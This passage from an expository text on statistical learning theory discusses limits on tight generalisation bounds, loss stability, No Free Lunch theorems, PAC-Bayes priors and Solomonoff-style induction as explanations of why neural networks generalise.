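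They prove that no such formula exists when $n\le d/2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. To see why, suppose the class shatters $d$ points and the sample covers half of them. The formula receives a predictor that fits the sample. The algorithm may favour this predictor, which happens to be correct everywhere and so has zero risk. Or it may have picked the predictor arbitrarily from those that fit, in which case the predictor is wrong on about half of the unseen points and has a risk of about 1/4. The formula has the same input in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

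A formula that also takes the algorithm into account can rule out one of these stories for some learners, but not for all. Suppose that inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd and 0 otherwise. Two different rules of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned rule has a risk of either 0 or 1/2. Some learners return a rule from a particular set whenever one fits the sample. They do well when the true rule is in the set. But a rule from the set can also fit a sample labelled by a rule outside it, and then the risk is 1/2.

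In a version with 11 possible labels and fewer than $d$ examples, no formula can guarantee an estimate within 0.45 of the risk with probability 0.6, even if it uses a complete description of the algorithm. Choosing between the two possible risks by coin toss is right with probability 0.5.

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relax the requirement. They draw the distribution at random from a fixed family and require only that the estimate be accurate with high probability over that draw and the sample. If an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the population risk, adding $\varepsilon$ to it gives an upper bound that is at most $2\varepsilon$ too high.

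They prove that for any class with large VC dimension $d$ and any sample size $n\le\sqrt d/10$, there are a set $F$ of predictors and a family of distributions with the following property. If a learner returns a member of $F$ whenever one fits the sample, every estimate of its risk is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6.

A related theorem concerns sets of about $2^n$ nearly uncorrelated functions. Each wrong function fits all $n$ examples with probability about $2^{-n}$, so on average about one wrong function fits them along with the right one. For independent random functions, a short calculation shows that any estimate is off by about 1/4 or more on at least 26% of samples. The theorem makes weaker assumptions and guarantees 16%.

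These learners are unstable, because adding or removing one example can switch them between a perfect function and a useless one. Conversely, the 2025 paper proves that a tight bound exists if the learner is sufficiently loss-stable, meaning that removing several examples hardly changes its loss on the distributions in the family. To see why stability helps, suppose we remove 1,000 of 50,000 examples, train on the rest and measure the error on the removed ones. If the removal hardly changes the loss, that error also estimates the risk of the learner trained on all 50,000.

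Gastpar and colleagues relate the existence of a tight bound to the conditional variance of the loss, which is how much the risk still varies once we know the sample. If many distributions could have produced the sample, and the predictor does well on some of them and badly on others, we cannot calculate from the sample whether its risk is low or high.

Stability plays a different role here than in the classical bounds, where a small $\gamma$ proves that the gap is small for every distribution. Loss stability over a family makes the risk measurable from the training data, whether the risk is high or low. A tight bound obtained this way would give a valid number, but it would be closer to cross-validation than to an explanation.

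None of these theorems rules out a bound that is tight for SGD on natural images and loose elsewhere. In their earlier paper, Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions it is meant to be tight for, or what the algorithm cannot learn. They accept that others may not consider uniform tightness important.

### Why training error is low in the first place

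A generalisation bound adds a penalty to the empirical risk, and we have to measure that risk. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that the bound therefore explains only half of generalisation. A small class of predictors prevents overfitting, but the bound does not guarantee that the class contains a predictor that fits the problem.

The paper's example uses functions from the numbers 0–18 to themselves, with arithmetic modulo 19. We observe that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and want to predict the value at 0. The function $f_1(x)=x$ fits all three observations and gives 0, but $f_2(x)=x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ also fits them and gives 9. The class of functions $a_1x+a_0$ contains $f_1$, and the class of functions $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ contains $f_2$. Each class has 361 members, so the union bound gives both the same penalty and offers no reason to try one before the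 other.

No Free Lunch theorems make the point general. For any given value, exactly one in 19 of the functions that agree with the observations takes that value at 0. We cannot avoid this conclusion by pointing to past problems on which simple functions worked, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it.

The same conclusion follows from PAC-Bayes. Under a uniform prior over all functions, fitting true labels requires as much divergence from the prior as fitting random ones, so the bound is no lower than the error rate of guessing. The bound can be lower only if the prior favours some functions over others, and whether it favours the right ones depends on how inputs and labels are related in the world.

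The claim therefore correctly describes what the theorems contain, but it is weaker as an objection to using bounds to explain the generalisation gap. In practice we observe the training error, and a bound can explain why a network with a short description and a low training error will also do well on new data. No Free Lunch also weights every possible function equally, including the vast majority that look like random noise, and there is little reason to think that real problems arise this way.

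The paper itself proposes favouring predictors that a short program can produce from the information already available. This leads to a version of Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average over all computer programs. No computer can calculate this average exactly. The method's total loss exceeds that of any competitor by at most a constant plus the information that the competitor's code contains about the data beyond what was already available. Because this guarantee is relative to other predictors, it does not imply that the predictions will be accurate, as the paper acknowledges. It too leaves open why real data are predictable.

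Neural networks may have a similar preference. The paper cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of weight settings computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random-weight prior would then give these functions extra mass. If narrow networks can fit the data, this puts prior mass on functions that fit, as a low PAC-Bayesian bound requires. It is still unknown whether this preference extends to short programs in general, and how it affects the networks that practical optimisers find.
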